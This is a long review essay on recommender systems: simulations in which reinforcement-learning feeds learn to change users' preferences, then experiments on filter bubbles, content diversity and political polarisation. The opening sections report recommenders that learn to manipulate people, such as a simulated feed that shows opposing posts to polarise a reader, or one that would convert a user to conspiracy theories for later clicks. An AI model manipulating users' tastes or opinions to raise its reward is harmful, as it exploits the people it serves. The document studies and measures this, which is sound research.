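Software that learns only from its immediate score shouldn't learn to choose recommendations that make users easier to predict later, because its training doesn't reward the later gain. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which cooperating lowered a learner's score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point at the next step. Learners trained on their immediate score almost never cooperated. The researchers then trained many copies side by side, periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate score.

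They also built a simulated news service in which showing an article always raised interest in its topic, and users came less often if the top articles didn't interest them. Selection among copies of the recommenders made them accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers emphasise that they built the simulation so that interests would change even without selection. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news service.

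An ordinary company runs a slow form of the same selection if it trains its ranker on today's clicks but keeps whichever version of the feed has the best retention after three months.

### Polarising a simulated reader

Some systems plan ahead explicitly. Reinforcement learning trains software to maximise its total reward over many steps, so it can learn to give up a click now for several later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this "user tampering" when it involves changing the user's opinions or preferences. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if it sometimes recommends something other than what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations couldn't change people. The feed that shows Ruth tennis isn't tampering, even if she comes to like tennis more, because it would have shown her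 tennis either way. The feed that plans 1,000 videos ahead and shows her jazz is tampering, because it wouldn't have learned to show her jazz if recommendations couldn't change her.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 political posts in a row for one reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. The crucial assumption was that seeing posts from the opposing side made readers more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 percent chance. They based this on research into polarisation, but simplified it heavily.

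The recommender learned a three-phase plan. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the reader was on, the next quarter showing mostly posts from the opposite side, and the rest showing posts from the reader's own side. It used the same plan on readers who weren't part of its training, but not on centrists, whom the opposing posts didn't change.

This could increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the left-wing reader's click rate on left-wing posts to the 75 percent limit. The feed would lose 2.4 clicks by showing those eight posts, but it would then gain an extra 0.35 clicks on each left-wing post, so it would make up the loss after seven of them.

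Yet a much cruder recommender did about as well. It chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising plan, although a less harmful one earned similar rewards. At least in their simulation, a company could therefore avoid this kind of tampering without losing much engagement.

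### Estimating a shift before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that, before releasing a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change users' preferences. A model trained on past sessions infers what users want at each moment from what they saw and chose. The company then runs the new recommender on simulated users, step by step, and compares the changes in their preferences with those that random recommendations would have produced.

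Carroll and colleagues ran their tests on simulated users, because researchers cannot directly observe real people's true preferences. These users tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to serve well. The researchers also made simulated users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a feed could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | The same choices scored by users' original tastes |
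|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about a third, but users ended up making choices that had no value by their original standards. The penalty largely fixed this problem. The paper describes the resulting loss of engagement as slight, although it is about 30 percent.

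The method has to assume a rule connecting what people want to what they click, so it has the same difficulties as inferring preferences from behaviour. Random recommendations are also an odd standard for how someone would develop naturally. The comparison can still be useful despite these flaws. If a new feed would move thousands of people towards the same narrow set of tastes and a random one wouldn't, a company would have good reason to investigate before launch.

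### How far ahead a feed should plan

Recommenders that plan ahead can score higher by changing what users want, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that stopping them from planning ahead doesn't always prevent this. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. Showing him the first scores −100, because he still objects, and each one after that scores +100. A system that plans one step ahead therefore shows him none. Over two steps, showing them would break even, and over three or more it scores higher than leaving him alone. They prove more generally that when a change in someone is permanent and the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it, any system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change.

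Clickbait is the opposite case, because it gets clicks now but makes people trust the feed less later. A system that optimises only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Planning ahead therefore rewards some kinds of harmful influence and discourages others, so no single horizon is safe in every case.

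Changing whose wishes count doesn't solve this. If the system serves what Bob wants at the start, and he already believes in conspiracy theories, it will keep showing them to him for ever, even if he later has doubts. If it serves what he wants at the end, it does best by converting him. The researchers compared eight such goals and found that each either encouraged influence people might object to or was too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal allows only what every possible version of Bob would prefer to having no system, which in his case means the system does nothing.

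### Users who pull back

The people in these models mostly accept what is recommended to them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) instead model someone who notices that their opinions are drifting and clicks less. Opinions range from −1 to 1. A click moves the person's opinion towards the recommended item, while their original opinion and the people around them constantly influence it.

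Suppose Ruth's opinion starts at 0, the feed always recommends items at 1, and nobody else influences her. Each time she clicks, her next opinion is 0.3 times her original one, plus 0.3 times her current one, plus 0.4 times the item's. If she keeps clicking, her opinion settles at about 0.57. If she then stops, her original and current opinions count equally, so the drift halves at each step, to 0.29, then 0.14.

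In the model, a reactive user cuts their chance of clicking by a fixed factor whenever their opinion moves too far from where it began. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the feed and other people influence the user strongly enough, that chance eventually falls to zero. The user's opinion then returns to where it started if there is no social influence. Otherwise, the feed can still affect them through friends who keep clicking. Clicking less also means giving up what the user enjoyed about the items, so it is worthwhile only for someone who cares enough about keeping their original opinion.

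The user stops clicking partly because the rule can only lower their chance of clicking. A real person might well start clicking again once they felt like themselves. The model also treats every change of opinion as a loss, even when it comes from learning something, and it assumes that people can tell how far they have drifted. If Ruth believed she had always liked gossip, she would be unlikely to pull back from it.

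### Do feeds profit from predictable people?

Critics often claim that engagement-maximising feeds benefit from making people more predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work on estimating shifts, gives "changing preferences in ways that make users more predictable" as its example of manipulation.

Predictable behaviour helps a feed when it makes choosing videos easier. Predictability alone has little value, since someone who ignores every video is perfectly predictable. Suppose Ruth clicks on 90 percent of tennis videos and 10 percent of jazz videos every evening. Her neighbour is just as keen, but is in the mood for tennis or jazz at random, and clicks on 90 percent of videos that match the mood and 10 percent of the others. A feed that can't tell the neighbour's mood gets 90 clicks per 100 videos from Ruth and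 50 from the neighbour. It would gain 40 clicks per 100 videos by making the neighbour's tastes as steady as Ruth's.

A feed can also gain by making people keener, which is easy to mistake for making them more predictable. When Ruth's interest in tennis rose from 52 to 72 percent, she became both keener and more predictable, but the extra clicks came from her keenness. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier model in which recommendations made opinions more extreme and extreme opinions raised engagement, which can happen without users becoming more predictable.

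A feed can learn to make people predictable only if its training rewards later engagement as well as the next click, over a period long enough for the change in their behaviour to increase engagement. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions might just as well produce users who reliably ignore everything.

It's unclear how many deployed rankers meet these conditions. X's published formula contains no term for how a post might change Ruth's later responses, but Kasirzadeh and Evans say that platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, and the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues cites work at YouTube and Meta. Even when a ranker is built to predict only the next click, the company may choose its weights by their effect on retention. That could favour a version of the feed that happens to make people's tastes steadier, but choosing among a few dozen versions could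 hardly produce a plan tailored to Ruth.

None of the simulations can show that real feeds benefit from changing users, because the researchers built that benefit into the simulations. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate users' preferences in practice.

A company could test the claim that feeds trained for long-term engagement work partly by making people more predictable. It would randomly assign people to a feed trained to maximise engagement over several months or to one trained only to get the next response, then show everyone the same random selection of posts for a week. If the claim is right, a new model given equal amounts of data from each group should predict the long-term group more accurately, and the people who became more predictable should account for much of that group's extra engagement. The company would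 also have to follow up everyone who left, since accuracy rises when unpredictable people leave.

That would show that the feed changed people and gained from it, but the change could still be a by-product, as it was when Ruth came to like tennis. If the feed gave up clicks early on, that would be evidence that training had favoured the change because it brought more clicks later. Feeds also give up clicks when they try out unfamiliar posts to learn what someone likes, but this stops being useful once they have learned it. If a feed kept showing people posts that it confidently predicted they would ignore, and did so only with people whose later clicks more than made up for the loss, tampering would be the most likely explanation.

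## Evidence on whether recommenders narrow people's choices

Simulated users grow alike or drift to extremes partly because of the rules researchers wrote for how they choose. Studies of real people by shops, streaming services and outside researchers seem to contradict each other. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because "diversity" can mean the range of one person's choices, the differences between people, or how evenly sales are spread over a catalogue.

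### Range, similarity and concentration

A person's range depends on how many categories of item they consume and how evenly they divide their time among them. A common measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* ln *s*, where *s* is each category's share of the person's viewing or listening time. Someone who watches only tennis scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between tennis and jazz scores 0.69.

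Similarity is the overlap between two people: of the items that either of them consumed, the share that both did.

Concentration is the extent to which a few items get most of the sales or views. The Gini coefficient measures it on a scale that starts at 0, when every item sells equally well, and approaches 1 as a single item gets all the sales. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the items' squared shares, so it also rises when a few items dominate.

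Suppose Ruth, her neighbour and her cousin each watch one topic, and a recommender then leads each of them to add a second. Each person splits their time equally between their two topics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Tennis | Tennis, gardening |
| Neighbour | Gardening | Gardening, tennis |
| Cousin | Chess | Chess, tennis |
| Topics per person | 1 | 2 |
| Average overlap between two people | 0% | 56% |
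| Share of viewing that goes to tennis | 33% | 50% |
| HHI | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The range of what each person watches has doubled, but people's choices have also become much more alike, and tennis now makes up half of all viewing. It would be accurate for a company to call this discovery or for a critic to call it homogenisation.

Users can also become more similar without their viewing becoming more concentrated. If all three had added videos about volcanoes, which none of them watched before, any two would overlap by a third, but each user's HHI would still be 0.33.

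### Pariser's claim

The American activist Eli Pariser popularised the worry about narrowing in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. As *Exploring the filter bubble* summarises it, the claim is that online personalisation could effectively isolate people from a variety of viewpoints or content. The claim is mainly about range, and specifically about narrowing caused by personalisation, so Ruth wouldn't be in a filter bubble in this sense if she watched only tennis because she had lost interest in everything else.

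The paper tested the claim on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get suggestions. Tien Nguyen (not the philosopher who wrote about value capture) explained the method in a 2014 blog post. The researchers ignored each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any, and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

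Nguyen found that the range of films recommended to people and the range of films they rated both narrowed over time. But people who followed the recommendations narrowed their choices less than people who ignored them. Nguyen concluded that people's choices naturally narrow as their preferences develop, and that recommenders can slow this.

The narrowing among people who ignored recommendations is a problem for Pariser's argument, because the recommendations can hardly have caused it. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with.

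A much larger study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), found the opposite association. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues studied over 100 million listeners, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. They gave each song a vector, learned from the playlists people make, and measured how close each listener's songs were to their average. Unlike entropy, this measure counts a funk song and a Gregorian chant as further apart than two Beatles songs. For the vast majority of listeners, the music they found themselves was more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to shift away from Spotify's selections.

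Anderson and colleagues don't claim that the recommendations caused the difference. People may put on an automatic playlist when they want similar music to cook to, and search for songs themselves when they want a change. The study's category of "programmed" listening also includes charts and playlists by Spotify's editors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

One way to reconcile such findings is to distinguish new items from new kinds of item. Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025), in *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*, studied about 50,000 users of the streaming service Deezer. They concluded that its recommendations may introduce people to more new artists than they would find alone, but that these artists are more similar to one another. In one month, for example, a listener might discover thirty musicians who all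 play the trumpet in much the same style. Her range would have grown if measured by the number of artists, but it might have shrunk if measured by how similar their music is.

### What happens when a company assigns the recommendations

Experiments avoid self-selection because the company chooses at random which users get which recommendations. The results still depend on what the comparison group sees.

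In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations and found that recommenders can help people find new products while also reinforcing the popularity of existing hits, as in the table above. Recommenders that rely on past purchases can't suggest something that hardly anyone has bought. When Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the same pattern with Amazon data, collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent.

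Lee and Hosanagar (2017) later tested this in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, a two-week experiment with 1,138,238 people at a large North American retailer. They compared shoppers who saw no recommendations with shoppers who saw either "customers who viewed this also viewed" or the equivalent for purchases. Both kinds of recommendation made total sales more concentrated, and the purchase-based kind had the stronger effect.

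Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but popular products gained more. For example, if a niche book's sales rise from 10 to 12 while a bestseller's rise from 100 to 150, the niche book's share of their combined sales falls from 9 percent to 7 percent.

Lee and Hosanagar found no clear narrowing in what individual shoppers bought. This isn't strong evidence that none occurred, because only about 1.5 percent of the shoppers bought anything, and those who did averaged two or three purchases, which makes it hard to measure the range of a person's choices.

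Spotify's experiment with podcasts found nearly the reverse. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) report that in spring 2019 Spotify recommended ten podcasts to each of 852,937 subscribers who had never played one on the service. One group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The other saw ten that a model had picked based on their music listening.

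Personalised recommendations raised the number of podcasts people played by 28.9 percent, mostly because more people tried one. Among those who listened to any, each person's listening was less varied on average, with entropy across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, 11.5 percent lower. Listeners also became less alike, as their mixes of categories were about 6 percent further from the average mix.

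The 11.5 percent isn't strictly a causal effect, because the personalised recommendations changed who became a listener. Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found that entropy fell by 0.07. That is roughly the drop when someone goes from splitting their listening 70–30 between two categories to splitting it 77–23. This narrowing is noticeable but far from isolating.

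The experiment also lasted only two weeks, and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. Someone who likes the first podcast they try may stay with it for the whole two weeks, while someone given a poor match may try several others. Some of the narrowing may therefore have happened because the personal picks were good.

Holtz and colleagues found a smaller narrowing, 3.3 percent, in podcasts that people started from other parts of the app. They suggest that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves. That is possible, but people who discover a podcast on the shelf and later search for it would produce the same result without any change in taste.

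The largest recent experiment, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), covered 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. Some kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the rest got each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements lowered concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays. The top 5 percent of titles lost share of plays, mostly to moderately popular titles, while the less popular half of the catalogue barely gained.

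Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the recommender suggesting a hit when it has too little data to tell whether someone would like a modestly popular Danish thriller. A better model needs less data to identify the people who would like the thriller, but it still can't reliably match viewers to a film that almost nobody has played. This could also explain why the retailer's older, simpler method concentrated sales while Netflix's improvements spread viewing out.

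| Experiment | Alternative | One person's range | Across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, online shop | No recommendations | No clear change | Sales more concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues, podcasts | List of popular podcasts | 11.5% lower entropy among listeners | Listeners less alike |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | The same recommender without two months of updates | 1.2% more titles | Plays less concentrated |

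The Netflix result can't show whether personalisation as a whole widens or narrows what people watch, because both groups had personal recommendations. The effect on individuals is also small. If members played 20 titles each over the two months, a 1.2 percent increase would be about one extra title for every four members. The extra title may also have been similar to what the member already watched, because the experiment counted titles and not how much they differed. All six authors worked for Netflix, which would presumably rather publish this result than the opposite one, although the size of the experiment makes a chance finding unlikely.

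### Bots on TikTok and YouTube

Researchers outside a company usually can't assign people to different feeds, so many run audits with bots instead. These automated accounts watch videos according to a rule and record what the feed offers next.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) found that bots with different interests were shown much more content matching those interests, usually within their first 200 videos. The variety of videos then declined gradually but did not disappear. *PersonaAct* (2026) used more lifelike agents, based on user profiles, and also found that variety fell as they used the Chinese video platform Bilibili. It then measured how easily an agent could move away from its established topics. One profile scored 0.27 on Bilibili and 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so this seems to depend on the platform as well as the person.

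A bot that finishes every cooking video and skips everything else has no other interests for a feed to detect. It can show how quickly a feed responds to single-minded behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) makes a similar criticism of artificial behaviour. It found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and their findings soon went out of date. It also notes that in several previous studies, bots escaped their bubbles by deliberately switching to other content.

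*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users may spend a session in a narrow "micro-bubble" and still see a broad range of videos over time. If a user watched forty videos about grouting on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, an audit of Tuesday alone would show a bubble that a comparison of whole months might not detect.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made their bots more realistic by giving them real people's viewing histories. They chose 125 users from a large American panel, deliberately including a high proportion who watched far-right videos. For each user, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube would treat the bots alike. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top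 suggestion in YouTube's sidebar, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.

On average, the bots that followed the suggestions watched less partisan videos than the person had. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

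This is good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube pulls passive viewers towards extremes, at least for 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence about narrowing, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how partisan the videos were, not how many subjects they covered. They also call the difference between a person's path and the suggested path the person's "preference". But YouTube may have suggested some of those 60 videos to the person, and its earlier suggestions may have helped form the habits the person brought to the experiment.

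### Her selection and the feed's

The evidence partly supports both critics, who tend to blame recommenders for narrowing, and defenders, who tend to blame users. The choices of MovieLens users who didn't take recommendations still narrowed, and far-right YouTube viewers chose videos that were more partisan than those the site recommended. But Spotify randomly assigned personalised recommendations in its experiment, so differences in taste can't explain why the listeners who received them became less alike.

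The effects of a user's taste and the feed's selection also multiply. Suppose Ruth is twice as likely to click on a tennis video as on a jazz video. From a list with equal numbers of each, 67 percent of her clicks would go to tennis. If the feed copies that ratio and shows her two tennis videos for every jazz video, she will click on tennis four times as often as jazz, raising its share to 80 percent. A neighbour who liked both equally would give tennis 67 percent of clicks from that second list. Either cause alone would therefore have produced 67 percent, and the feed showed Ruth more tennis only because of her earlier clicks, so there is no single correct way to divide the 80 percent between the two causes.

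Pariser's claim has survived only in a weaker form when we ask what would happen if the feed were different. A feed often shows people more of what they have already responded to, and sometimes narrows what they consume. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of the research, finds that the evidence fits narrowed or differentiated exposure better than total isolation. The retailer's recommendations also sent similar shoppers to the same products, whereas Pariser expected people to be shut into separate worlds.

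### Charts, editors and chronological feeds

Nobody chooses from a whole catalogue unaided, so it is useful to compare recommenders with other ways of making a selection, such as a bestseller list, which gives everyone the same suggestions. In Spotify's experiment, each listener shown lists of popular podcasts heard a wider range of categories, on average, than those given personalised recommendations, but listeners' choices were more alike and fewer people tried a podcast at all. That similarity might appeal to someone who values shared culture, but probably not to someone who makes podcasts on a niche subject such as beekeeping.

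Editors don't reliably widen people's choices either. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of Deezer, found that editorial and algorithmic recommendations could move listeners' range in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. It also found that French radio stations usually repeated songs more than listeners did when they chose their own music, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Whether radio or streaming is more diverse can therefore depend on the measure.

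Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, *The editor vs. the algorithm*, in which personalising a news website narrowed what each reader read, including in sections that weren't personalised. This is closer to Pariser's worry than anything about podcasts, because he was concerned with viewpoints as well as entertainment. An editor who puts a flood in Bangladesh on the front page shows it to readers who have never clicked on Bangladesh, but the same editor may also leave the flood out for everybody.

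A chronological feed limits Ruth differently, by showing her only the accounts she follows. If she follows forty tennis players and her sister, her feed will be mostly tennis even without a recommender. Frequent posters also take up more of it, a complaint Mosseri made about brands on Instagram. An engagement-ranked feed can show her posts from strangers, which may widen her range or add more tennis, depending on how it selects the strangers.

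In *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used a 2018 French survey to match streaming platform users with similar non-users. The users had more varied tastes in music, films and especially television. Matching can't rule out that curious people are more likely to subscribe, and the comparison covers everything about a platform, including its enormous catalogue, not just its recommender. Coavoux and Aussant suspect that platforms matter mainly through their effect on cultural markets. Recommendations could be narrowing a viewer's choice within a catalogue that is still far wider than the three channels she grew up with.

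### A settled taste and a trapped one

A woman who plays only Bach after thirty years of listening widely has the same listening entropy as a woman who has never heard anything else. Few people would think the first woman had lost much, since she knows what she is giving up and may have chosen it after a great deal of reflection. The second may love Bach just as much, but she has had no chance to find out whether she would love other music more.

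Anderson and colleagues found that the variety of a person's listening in one month correlated at 0.56 with its variety a year later, even after allowing for changes in how much the person listened. They take this as a sign that variety is an inherent trait. It may be, but a feed that kept offering the same things would also help keep a listener's range stable, so the correlation doesn't establish why people's ranges persist.

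Anderson and colleagues also found that people who listened to a wide range of music were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than equally active people who listened to a narrow range. This could mean that narrow listening becomes boring, which would be a loss to the listener. It could equally mean that people who love music listen widely and keep their subscriptions. To find out which, a company would have to widen the recommendations of randomly chosen listeners and see whether they stayed longer than the others.

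*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) offers rare, limited evidence that a recommender can confine users' tastes. It reports an experiment on a short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep, but only for randomly chosen users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

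Luo and colleagues argue that the feed had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and rarely showed them enough of it to correct the error. The campaign accidentally interrupted this cycle. Before it, a user who would have loved celebrity videos could have had much the same log as a user with no interest in them.

The random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but not whether users already had the taste or a week of celebrity videos created it. Luo and colleagues use other evidence, such as differences between users who had previously seen more or less of this content, to argue that the feed was learning about existing demand.

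If Ruth sees a fair amount of jazz, opera and gardening and then goes back to tennis, that is some reason to think her taste is settled. If she stays with the jazz, earlier recommendations may have kept her from it, or her taste may have changed. She could help distinguish these explanations by saying whether she had wanted more jazz all along, though people don't always remember accurately what they used to want.

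Seeing a wider range of videos isn't always a benefit, either. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, users discovered videos they evidently wanted to watch, but many did so at three in the morning, when the platform had been encouraging them to sleep.

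## Evidence on whether recommenders change people's values

The users who discovered celebrity videos at three in the morning may have acquired a new taste, but they could still care about everything they cared about before. When critics say that feeds change who people are, they usually mean a larger change, in the standards by which people judge themselves and others.

### Moods, opinions, habits and values

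The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used to re-rank feeds, describes values as standards for what is good or bad that apply across situations. Suppose Ruth spends an evening reading furious posts about a plan to close her town's public tennis courts. She goes to bed angry, which is a mood. She decides that the council leader should resign, which is an opinion. The next evening she opens the app again without thinking, which is a habit. Her values might be the same, since she may want the leader to go because she has always cared about fairness. Her values would have changed if she came to care more about humiliating the other side than about fairness, and this showed in how she voted, how she ran the tennis club and what she praised in her children.

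To show that a feed changed people's values, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different feeds, measure their values before and after, and check whether any difference lasted once everyone had the same feed again. The main experiments on feeds haven't done this. Most experiments measure political attitudes over days or weeks. Epstein and colleagues asked X users about their values, but didn't test whether the feed had changed those values.

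Many studies measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is probably closer to a value than an opinion on a minor issue is, because it concerns how someone regards millions of other people. But a good or bad week of news can move these ratings by a few degrees.

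### Switching ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts, or posts from people who shared the user's politics. These didn't change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

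Defenders of ranking can fairly cite these results, but the people who lost the ranked feed had already used it, many of them for years. If ranking once led a user to follow three angry commentators, a chronological feed will still show her posts from all three.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning X's ranked feed on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76 percent were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent were using the chronological one, so random assignment moved some people onto the ranked feed and others off it.

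| Change, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

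Only the first four effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant in the table, and they are small. A randomly chosen person who switched to ranking would hold more pro-Kremlin views than a randomly chosen person who stayed with the chronological feed about 53 times in 100. About 25 percent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed.

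X's ranked feed showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that in a chronological feed at the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60 percent more common for people who had switched to ranking than for those who had not. Switching back would therefore not have removed those accounts from their feeds. People who switched ranking off also kept following the same accounts as before, which may be why their opinions didn't change.

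But nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so the conclusion that the effect lasts comes from comparing two groups. People who start with a chronological feed are unusual because they had to choose it. They were somewhat older and more educated, and more of them used X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who has deliberately avoided ranking might react to it more strongly than most people.

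Of all these outcomes, policy priorities come closest to values, because they concern what people think matters most. Those who switched to the ranked feed put more weight on issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. But someone who reads reports of twenty burglaries in a month may move crime up their list without caring any more about safety than before. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

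### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the number of hostile political posts people saw. In the summer of 2024, the researchers had 1,256 American users of X install a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four.

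After three normal days, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed and cut the number people saw by 91 percent. Afterwards, those people rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group did. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Warmth towards the other party fell by 2.48 degrees.

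Piccardi and colleagues calculate that changes of this size normally take the American public three years or more. This comparison may overstate the week's effect, because they surveyed people just after the experiment and can't say how long the change lasted. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which may reflect the same imprecision. Still, about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

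The same experiment affected people's anger while they were scrolling but had no clear lasting effect on their emotions. During scrolling, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. When the researchers asked afterwards about emotions over the past week, the differences were no longer significant.

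Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension gave each person in the treated groups one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. One moved up posts that expressed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees.

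Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Empathy is probably the closest of these to a value. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Ranking Challenge's own account of the project, also reports a small increase in social trust and acknowledges that 0.03 standard deviations is a small change.

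If shifts in feeling added up week after week, six months of treatment should have had a far larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The effect may instead level off quickly. But the two treatments were different, and the longer one worked only on desktop computers, so people would still have seen the ordinary ranking on their phones. Survey responses also fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end, although the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

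### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose four more videos, one at a time, each from a list of four suggestions. For some people, three suggestions agreed with the video they had just seen and one disagreed. Others got two of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

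The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions on the two policies. The share of chosen videos that were liberal rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. In one experiment, the slanted suggestions made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made moderates whose opening video was conservative more conservative by 0.05. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, including those on trust in the media and on affective polarisation.

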